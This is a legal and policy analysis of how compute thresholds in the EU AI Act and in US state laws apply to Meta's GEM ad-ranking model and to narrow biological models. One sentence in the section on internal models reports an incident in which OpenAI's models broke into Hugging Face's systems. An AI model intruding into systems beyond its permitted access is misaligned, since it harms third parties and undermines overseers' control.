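LinkedIn's 360Brew, a 150-billion-parameter model that receives its tasks as written instructions, comes closer to showing a new kind of ability. According to *360Brew* (2025), it can handle new parts of LinkedIn's service and unfamiliar ranking tasks from an engineer's description alone. But 360Brew shares the basic architecture of a chatbot's language model and reads ordinary text, so its flexibility is weak evidence of what would happen if Meta scaled up GEM. 360Brew does show why a blanket exemption for "recommender models" would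 be a mistake. A company could use a general-purpose model to recommend jobs or videos, and the model would keep its other abilities. YouTube's Gemini-based recommenders raise the same concern.

The evidence so far shows that language models become better recommenders as they grow, but no published study shows a click predictor becoming anything like a language model as it grows.

### Narrow models that are dangerous at low compute

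Biology provides the best argument against exempting models just because they are narrow. Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can help scientists design new ones. The same ability might help someone make a more dangerous virus or toxin. President Biden's 2023 executive order therefore set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on such data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

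It's unclear whether 10^23 was a good choice. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. The word "primarily" also left a loophole, because a developer could keep biological data below half of the total and face only the general threshold. Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, had some biological abilities but probably fell outside the biological category because less than half of its training data was biological.

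Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold suited biological models. In 2024, research on scaling laws for these models was scarce, and data quality seemed to matter much more for them than for general-purpose models. Specialized biological tools also needed only about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

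President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 ended the federal threshold, but the models kept growing. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released the following month, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6PD formula, which is 22 times the old threshold. In September 2025, researchers at the institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory.

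The result shows that a narrow model can acquire a serious ability within its own domain, although these viruses don't infect people and designing them is far from designing a pandemic. As a precaution unrelated to compute, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data.

By the estimates in the previous section, GEM would pass Evo 2's total compute in about two weeks, but that would not make it the greater biological threat. Compute may help compare one DNA model with another, but it is almost meaningless as a measure of danger across domains. A drafter who wants to exempt ad-ranking models should therefore base the exemption on their lack of dangerous abilities, because an exemption for all narrow models would also cover biological ones.

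### Harm through reach and design

A recommender can't help anyone build a weapon, but it can affect what hundreds of millions of people see. The best evidence about such effects comes from randomized experiments on social media feeds. These tested the ranking of posts, not ads, so they are only indirect evidence about GEM.

For the largest study, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* covers about 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. That group spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about 15 percent more political content and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but less content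 with uncivil language. Their political knowledge and hostility toward the other party didn't change significantly.

A smaller experiment did find an effect on hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign and reordered their feeds for ten days with a browser extension. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, then showed some participants more of them and others fewer. Seeing more of these posts made people feel colder toward the other party, and seeing fewer made them feel warmer, by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

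The two results are compatible. Switching to a newest-first feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed the prominence of one type of post. The effect they found is modest for an individual but could matter across a platform. Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure any effects of using a ranked feed for years.

Neither experiment varied the training compute of the platform's ranking model. They changed which posts people saw, and that was enough to change people's behavior or attitudes. Less compute also doesn't reliably mean less harm, since a newest-first feed needs no trained model, yet on Facebook it exposed people to more untrustworthy content.

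The number of people a model can affect is just as loosely tied to its training compute. Kuaishou's deployed version of GR4AD has only 0.16 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3, yet the company's advertising system serves more than 400 million users. The same model on a small shopping site would take the same compute to train but could affect far fewer people.

Compute has some bearing on these harms, because an ad model that predicts behavior more accurately may help a company exploit people's weaknesses, for instance by finding the users most likely to gamble. The 4.3 percent rise in conversions at Meta shows that better ranking changes what people do, but not how much of the change was harmful, since ads for things people want would also raise conversions. A regulator would have to look at which ads the system shows, to whom, and with what results.

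### Hooker's criticism and the filter reply

The argument so far is based on the assumption that compute thresholds work tolerably well for general-purpose models. Hooker disputes this and considers them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and might itself have to comply with such rules. Cohere published a shorter version of Hooker's argument as a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

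One objection to a fixed compute threshold is that small models keep catching up with large ones, so the threshold would eventually miss models as capable as those it once caught. Better data and training methods let Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperform the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The example is less dramatic when measured by compute. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The 6PD formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, trained on about 3.5 trillion.

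Hooker also argues that scaling laws predict loss well, but regulators need to know when a dangerous ability will appear, and forecasts of particular abilities have a poor record. None of the AI laws that use a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 explains why danger should begin at that number. This is a strong objection to treating a threshold as a scientific boundary, but a weaker one to the claim that, with similar methods, a model trained with a hundred times as much compute will usually be more capable.

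Another problem is that developers can improve a model without adding much to its training compute, by letting it search the web or take more time on each answer. Hooker cites estimates that such improvements are worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could match those above it if its user uses enough compute when running it. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model. Heim and Koessler expected such methods to bring steady gains but not to let a model skip several generations. They wrote before companies began selling models designed to reason at length before answering, so the objection is stronger now than it was in 2024.

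Hooker's last main objection is that risk depends on the whole system in which a company uses a model, and many commercial systems pass data through several models in turn. This objection applies particularly well to recommenders. A count of GEM's operations doesn't show how Meta uses the smaller models that learn from GEM or what limits it places on them.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. If a threshold is only a first filter, as they propose, it doesn't matter much that 10^25 is a somewhat arbitrary number. The threshold only has to pick out a group of models that includes most of the dangerous ones and is small enough to examine.

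This is a good answer to complaints about false alarms if a developer can get a harmless model released from further duties at reasonable cost. The AI Act makes that difficult. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that a developer whose general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that it poses no systemic risk, but under the Act this argument is meant to succeed only "exceptionally". The paper came from a think tank, and two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the project, but the point rests on the Act's wording.

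The reply works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter excludes them from further review. A small model that learned from a large one may inherit some of its risks, as Meyers and colleagues note, while needing a fraction of the compute. Heim and Koessler would rely on other laws to cover low-compute models. That is reasonable only if those laws exist, and in the United States the main federal rule for biological models is no longer in force.

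*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some oppose them, and others would accept them only alongside measures that track risk more closely. Hooker is closer to this last group than the criticism might suggest. The essay proposes scoring models on several measures, including compute, and examining roughly the top 5 to 10 percent each year. It also suggests comparing general-purpose models with one another and specialized models with others in their own field.

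Putting recommenders and chatbots in separate groups would avoid comparing GEM with a chatbot, but it wouldn't exempt GEM. GEM would probably rank near the top of recommenders by compute, and a percentile rule always selects the highest-ranked models in a group. The regulator would still have to decide what kind of model the rule is meant to identify.

For general-purpose models, the concern is dangerous abilities such as hacking, and compute is a defensible way to decide which models to test first. For ad-ranking models, the plausible harms are manipulation, discrimination and the effects of reaching so many people. The number of users and the results of the ranking measure these harms much better than training compute, which measures them poorly. The evidence therefore supports exempting a model like GEM from rules aimed at dangerous general abilities, as long as its outputs stay as limited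 as they are now, but not from rules about how platforms treat their users.

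## Classifying an ad-ranking model under the EU AI Act

The AI Act draws a line close to the one this evidence supports. GEM is very probably not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, so the duties for such models don't apply to it, however much compute Meta uses. But no court has tested that reading, and one passage in the Act's preamble counts against it.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a chatbot or an ad service, and for the models inside them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Meta's ad system has to follow the rules for systems, including the bans on certain uses, however GEM is classified. The classification determines only whether Meta also has duties as the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the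 model and places it on the market under its own name.

According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider of a general-purpose AI model must document how it built and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The heavier duties to evaluate and reduce risks apply only to models with systemic risk.

### The definition in Article 3(63)

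Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the developer brings the model to market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" but does not require it, and it sets no compute threshold.

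GEM arguably meets the downstream requirement, because Meta transfers what it has learned to hundreds of smaller models. But it doesn't meet the requirement for a wide range of tasks, because GEM and the models that learn from it all predict how people will respond to what they see.

The Act doesn't define "distinct task", so a lawyer could argue that predicting clicks on Instagram videos and predicting purchases from the Facebook feed are two tasks. By that standard, almost any commercial model would be general-purpose. The European Commission seems to define tasks more broadly. Its guidelines describe playing "chess or video games" as a narrow set of tasks, although chess and a racing game have much less in common than the two kinds of ad prediction.

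### The Commission's criterion

Since the definition gives developers nothing to measure, the Commission added an "indicative criterion" in paragraph 17 of the guidelines. It has two parts, and a model has to meet both:

- its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

Text includes computer code. The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the number after deciding that several of its smaller reference models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

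GEM easily meets the compute part of the criterion, since Meta's chips perform 10^23 operations in about 14 hours by the main estimate above. But GEM outputs probabilities, so it fails the output part and therefore doesn't meet the criterion as a whole.

The Commission does not treat the criterion as "an absolute rule". Under paragraph 20, a model that fails the criterion is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks either of these qualities.

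The guidelines apply these rules to a series of imaginary models, nearly all of them trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the developer trained the model on or for | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No |
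| Generating speech from text | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Filling in damaged parts of images | Yes | No |
| Generating music from text prompts | Yes | No |
| Generating sound effects | Yes | No |

Each "no" in the last column assumes that the model can do only a narrow set of tasks. The speech transcription example would not cover a model that could also hold a conversation.

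Six of the eight narrow models meet the criterion, and the Commission excludes them only because of what they can do. It counts the image upscaler as meeting the criterion, although an upscaler sharpens an existing image and the criterion mentions only images made from text. The exception in paragraph 20 therefore applies more often than the word "exceptionally" suggests. A drafter who copied the criterion without the exception would regulate transcription software as general-purpose AI.

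None of the examples is a recommender. The chess model is the closest match, since it uses a lot of compute for one kind of task and outputs moves, which are not among the listed outputs. GEM outputs the probability of a click, which is not listed either, so the same reasoning puts it outside the category because of both its output and its narrowness.

To classify GEM as a general-purpose AI model, the Commission would have to show that the model is exceptionally general despite producing no language. It could point out that GEM learns from ordinary posts as well as ads and applies what it learns on one app to another. That is a kind of generality, but it all serves the same prediction task, and the published studies of click predictors report no ability outside that task. Kuaishou's GR4AD is in much the same position, since the ad codes it generates are not language.

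### Could recital 98 catch a recommender?

Recital 98, one of the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble that explain its articles, points the other way. Under this recital, a model "should be considered to display significant generality" and broad competence if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by large-scale self-supervision. Read literally, this means a model that meets these size and training criteria counts as general without any test of its abilities.

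GEM exceeds the recital's parameter threshold by a factor of about a thousand. Nearly all of its trillions of parameters are in embedding tables, but the recital makes no exception for those, and Meta also reports billions of parameters in the layers that do the arithmetic. GEM's training data is also plainly large.

That leaves self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of its training data from other parts. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next word of a text. In supervised learning, each example comes with a separate label. GEM's training looks supervised because each example pairs a user and an ad with a label recording whether a click or purchase followed.

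The distinction is less clear for recommenders like Meta's HSTU, which treat a history of actions like a text. If a company trains such a model to predict the next action, the answer is already in the data, just as the next word is already in a text. A literal reader could then call the training self-supervised and the model general-purpose. Two recommenders that do the same job equally well could fall into different legal categories because their engineers arranged the training data differently.

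The literal reading will probably fail. In EU law, recitals help interpret the articles but can't override them, and Article 3(63) requires a model to have significant generality, however it was trained. Recital 99 also gives large generative models as the typical example of general-purpose AI because they can flexibly generate content for many tasks.

The Commission's examples support the same conclusion. It does not count a narrow weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose AI, without considering the model's parameters or training method. Yet developers commonly train weather models to predict the next state of the atmosphere from earlier ones, which is self-supervision in the same sense.

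The literal reading would also cover some ordinary software. An embedding table with 64 numbers for each of 16 million products contains just over a billion parameters, so a mid-sized online shop could become a provider of general-purpose AI. The Commission used the billion-parameter figure as a guide to compute. In the models it used to set the threshold, parameter counts of 0.6 to 3.8 billion corresponded to 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but that relationship doesn't hold for embedding tables.

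Some risk remains for Meta because "should be considered" is firm wording and the Court of Justice could disagree with the Commission's guidelines. A company in this position would do well to document what its model was trained to predict, what it can output and how it performs on other tasks.

### Why 10^25 FLOP changes nothing for GEM

By the main estimate, GEM passes 10^25 FLOP after 58 days of training. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies a general-purpose model with such capabilities as a model with systemic risk.

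The presumption of systemic risk covers only models that are already general-purpose. Under the article, a narrow model doesn't become general-purpose by reaching 10^25 FLOP or any higher number, so the definition has to be applied before the compute threshold. Someone who starts with GEM's compute total will conclude that it probably poses systemic risk, but the threshold doesn't apply because GEM doesn't meet the definition of a general-purpose model.

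The same limit applies to the Commission's power to designate models as having systemic risk on its own initiative. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions "reach", but it refers to the reach of general-purpose models, and the risk has to be specific to their high-impact capabilities. The Commission therefore can't use this power against a narrow ad-ranking model, even if the model chooses ads for hundreds of millions of people.

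### If the recommender can also write

Recommenders built on language models, such as LinkedIn's 360Brew and YouTube's Gemini-based ones, have a weaker case than GEM for falling outside the general-purpose AI category. If such a model can still generate text and its total compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, it meets the criterion, and the company has to rely on the exception for narrow models.

Article 3(63) concerns what a model can do, so the company can't avoid the general-purpose classification by using the model only for recommendations. A language model that can still write programs and answer questions remains general-purpose even if the surrounding software outputs only a ranked list. The company would need to show that specialized training had left the model unable to do other things well.

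Suppose Meta built GEM's successor on a language model, kept that model's ability to write text, and planned to train it for 90 days at GEM's estimated rate. The run would use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run, because they allocate the computing power in advance. Meta would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would cross the threshold, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. If Meta planned a shorter run, it would still have to track the total compute, including later retraining as the Commission's counting rules require.

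Meta could argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk, but it would bear the burden of proof. The Commission will consider whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and how far the model exceeds the threshold. It wants actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to include details such as the architecture, the amount of training data and the types of input and output.

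The best argument for a recommender would be that it is much less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level and expects that level to rise, so the provider of a model barely over 10^25 FLOP should find this easier to show as the leading models improve. A promise to use the model only for ads would probably not help, because the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to remove a model from the category and instead counts them toward the provider's duty to reduce risk.

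The duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the provider is making this argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, which could come up repeatedly for a recommender that its developer retrains every day.

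The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

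### Building on another company's model

Most companies that want a language-model recommender will start from someone else's model. Under the Commission's indicative threshold, such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it is a third of that, or about 2.4 × 10^23. A retailer that used 10^22 FLOP to train it to recommend shoes would reach about 4% of the limit. A company with hardware like GEM's would exceed the limit in about a day and a half of training.

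If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For Llama-3 8B, the substitute would be about a seventh of the real limit, so the company is better off looking up the parameter and token counts and estimating the compute from them.

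A company that crosses the limit has to document only its modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The rule works awkwardly when the modification makes a model narrower. The Commission treats a modifier as a provider because a large modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training that destroyed a language model's general abilities would change its generality, but the result would no longer be a general-purpose model. Paragraph 20 should then release the company if it can show that the abilities are gone, though the guidelines include no example of this.

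The one-third rule also applies only when one company modifies another's model. When a provider develops its own model further, the Commission considers the result part of the same model's lifecycle, however little compute is added. On this reading, a YouTube recommender that Google makes from Gemini is legally still Gemini, so Google's duties for Gemini extend to it. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether the original provider or someone else made a modification, and control of the model's parameters may be an important factor.

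### Models that never leave the company

Meta doesn't sell GEM or let outsiders download it, but that doesn't necessarily exempt it from the Act. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, covers providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. "Placing on the market" includes more than selling. The Commission's examples include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

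GEM would probably meet that description, because Meta sells ad placements to businesses and GEM's predictions help decide which ads people see. A company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own product also counts as having placed the model on the market. GEM is outside the general-purpose category because of its capabilities, but if it were inside, keeping it in-house would not exempt Meta from the duties.

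Models that support no product are harder to classify. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model it used only internally. Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act's scope. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, works through four readings of Article 2 that would cover internal models. One objection to these readings is the exception for scientific research and development, which Pistillo treats as particularly complex. A recommender that already serves customers could hardly use that exception.

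### What has changed since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

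If a court classified GEM as general-purpose, Meta might still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline applies to models placed on the market before August 2025, and GEM was already ranking ads in the second quarter of that year. It covers a model's whole lifecycle, including updates, but a version trained from scratch after the August 2025 cutoff would probably count as a new model and not qualify for the later deadline.

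Enforcement has so far focused on chatbot developers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There seems to be no public decision yet on whether a large narrow model is general-purpose, so the comparison between GEM and a chess program remains untested.

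The thresholds also appear unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the indicative figure. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add other indicators of capability through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amends the Act mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems and simplify compliance. It revises the definition of a safety component and adds definitions of smaller companies, but leaves Article 3(63) unchanged.

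One of its changes does matter for Meta because it gives the Commission the power to supervise AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, a legal category that includes Facebook and Instagram. That power applies whether or not the model inside is general-purpose.

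## Classifying the same model under American and Korean laws

The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes GEM, however much compute Meta uses. Some American rules also apply only to general models. Others covered any model above a set amount of compute, but all of these have been vetoed, revoked or replaced.

The American and Korean rules that could apply to an ad model all set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A version of GEM that has used 10^25 FLOP, which takes about two months by the main estimate, falls outside them. A version that has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP is past the threshold, and its classification depends on the rest of the definition. Using that much compute would take a little over three years at the same rate, or just under ten months if Meta quadrupled that rate.

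### California's foundation-model test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the law, a foundation model is one trained on "a broad data set", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks".

GEM clearly fails the second part because Meta designed it to output a few probabilities about one person and one ad. A foundation model has to meet all three parts, so SB 53 doesn't cover GEM even at 2 × 10^26 FLOP or more.

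The other two parts of the definition are harder to decide. GEM learns from ordinary posts as well as ads, across several apps, but the statute doesn't explain whether a huge record of one kind of behavior counts as "broad". Meta calls GEM a foundation model, and hundreds of smaller models learn from it. These all do much the same job, but "adaptable" also covers what a developer could do with further training. A model that has learned a lot about people's interests might help to suggest friends or spot fake accounts, and a court would have to decide whether those are distinctive tasks. The EU definition avoids some of this uncertainty because it depends on what a model can already do competently.

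The phrase "designed for" also has a weakness, because it depends on the developer's purpose. A company could train a very capable language model, use it only to rank ads, and argue that it never designed the model for general output. That argument is weaker if the company started from a general-purpose model, as Google did with its Gemini-based YouTube recommenders. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute and requires a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. But each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so Google would be the first to judge whether a recommender is still a version of Gemini.

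The definition also matters more in California than in Europe. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that EU developers can contest the presumption of systemic risk. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if its developer can show that it is harmless.

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. That list leaves out "foundation model", the term that excludes GEM. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favor a numerical threshold over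 a judgment about what a developer designed a model to do. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

### New York before and after its amendment

New York provides the clearest comparison because it replaced a definition that had no generality test with one that does. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (the RAISE Act, 2025) originally covered any AI model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and whose compute cost more than $100 million. Its definition of AI included systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which describes GEM well. The act also counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, so Meta could not have avoided it by using GEM only internally.

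The larger GEM would very probably have exceeded the act's $100 million cost threshold. On the main assumptions, each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 2 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours. The act priced compute at the average published rate for cloud services in the United States. Any rate above 89 cents per chip-hour puts the total over the threshold. At an assumed $3, the total is about $340 million.

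Continuous retraining could have changed the model's classification. The cost test covered only "the final training run", while the compute test had no such limit. If Meta had trained GEM with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then added 1.5 × 10^26 through daily updates, the first stage would have cost about $84 million at $3 per chip-hour. Meta could have argued that this stage was the final training run and the updates didn't count. To work for recommenders, a cost test needs to specify the period over which costs are counted, such as a year.

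The original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute used for distillation cost more than $5 million. An ad model distilled from GEM using 10^21 FLOP of its own would cost less than $2,000 to train at the same rate, so the clause would have mattered only for a much larger model distilled from GEM.

If the original version had stayed in force, Meta would have had to write and publish a safety protocol for GEM, test whether anyone could misuse it to cause "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. It's hard to imagine an ad ranker failing a test for either, but a first violation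 of the act could have cost Meta up to $10 million.

The wording on safety incidents also fits an ad ranker badly. One type of incident was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". GEM does this whenever it ranks ads, since users don't request them. Meta would not have had to report every ad, because an incident counted only if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Still, the drafters were evidently thinking of chatbots and agents, though their definition covered much more.

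According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original provisions, adopts California's three-part foundation-model test and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the compute figure of 10^26 but no longer covers the larger GEM, and it drops the cost test and the clause on distilled models. Legislators seem to have wanted to match California, and the exclusion of large ad models came with the borrowed language.

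The amendment also narrowed "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party. Even if GEM were a frontier model, Meta could argue that it never deploys it, because advertisers buy placements and don't get access to the model. The EU's rules apply more broadly to internal use. New York's law requires a large developer's safety framework to cover internal use, but the public report on each model is due only on deployment.

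### The Illinois version

Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same foundation-model test and 10^26 figure, so GEM is outside it at both sizes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the main duties start a year later.

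One small difference could matter to companies that build recommenders from other companies' language models. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose a retailer takes an open language model that took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and uses another 10^22 to train it to recommend shoes. The modified model's total compute is above the 10^26 threshold, but the retailer itself used far less, so it isn't a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

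Illinois defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This probably means the same thing as the other two states' definitions, but it's less explicit about whose compute counts. The retailer would have a good argument in Illinois, and the argument would be nearly certain to succeed in the other two states.

### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

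The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set reporting duties for developers of "dual-use foundation models". Among other things, these models had to learn from broad data, be useful in a wide range of contexts and perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security. GEM would not have met this definition. But the order left the technical conditions for reporting to the Commerce Department. Until the department set them, developers had to report "any model" that took more than 10^26 operations to train, whether or not it was general-purpose, with a lower threshold for biological models.

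On a plain reading, this interim criterion would have covered the larger GEM. Meta could have replied that "any model" meant any dual-use foundation model, since only developers of those models had to report. That argument is reasonable, but the interim criterion was meant to give companies a number they could apply before anyone had worked out the details. The dispute never arose. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

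The order separately required owners to report large computing clusters, whatever they trained on them, with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second at peak speed. The 4,000 chips in the main estimate have a combined 16-bit peak of 9 × 10^18, about 9 percent of the threshold, so GEM's hardware alone would not have triggered the requirement. A large enough data center would have, even if it ran only ad models.

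California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, had no generality test. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud compute. New York's original definition was very similar, and the larger GEM passes both tests by the same calculation. SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training began, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely.

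Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. A law against catastrophic harm that covers an ad ranker is a fair example of that problem. In his veto message, Newsom also objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones. Adding a generality test would have addressed the concern about breadth but strengthened his objection about specialized models.

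### When the company is covered and the ad model is not

If Meta also trained a language model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, that model would pass the foundation-model test and make Meta a frontier developer in all three states. Meta would be a "large" frontier developer because its annual revenue is above $500 million. The revenue test includes all revenue of a company and its affiliates, so the ad sales that GEM helps to bring in would count even though GEM itself is not covered.

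The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. Most of these duties apply to particular models. Meta would have to publish a report when it deploys the language model, but not when it updates GEM. Its safety framework must cover its frontier models but can omit GEM. If an intruder stole GEM's parameters, these laws would not require Meta to report the theft. California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, but this doesn't cover GEM because it isn't a foundation model.

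Other duties apply to the company. From January 2027, a large frontier developer in New York or Illinois must file a disclosure statement listing its name, addresses and major owners, and must help pay for enforcement. Meta would have to file one statement in each state because of its language model, and GEM would add nothing to it. If Meta failed to file, New York could fine it $1,000 a day. The ban on operating without a statement applies only to frontier models, so Meta could still legally run GEM.

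GEM could still affect the fee Meta pays. New York divides its costs among large developers in "pro rata shares", but the statute doesn't define the basis for those shares. If the regulator based them on total revenue, Meta's ad business would increase its fee.

Illinois law may lead an outside auditor to examine how Meta classified GEM. From 2028, large frontier developers must pay for a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor, who can see all the material reasonably needed, checks whether the developer has complied with the law. Leaving a covered model out of the framework would break the law, so an auditor could reasonably ask why a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP isn't in it. Meta would do well to have a written answer that describes GEM's outputs and explains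 why they aren't general.

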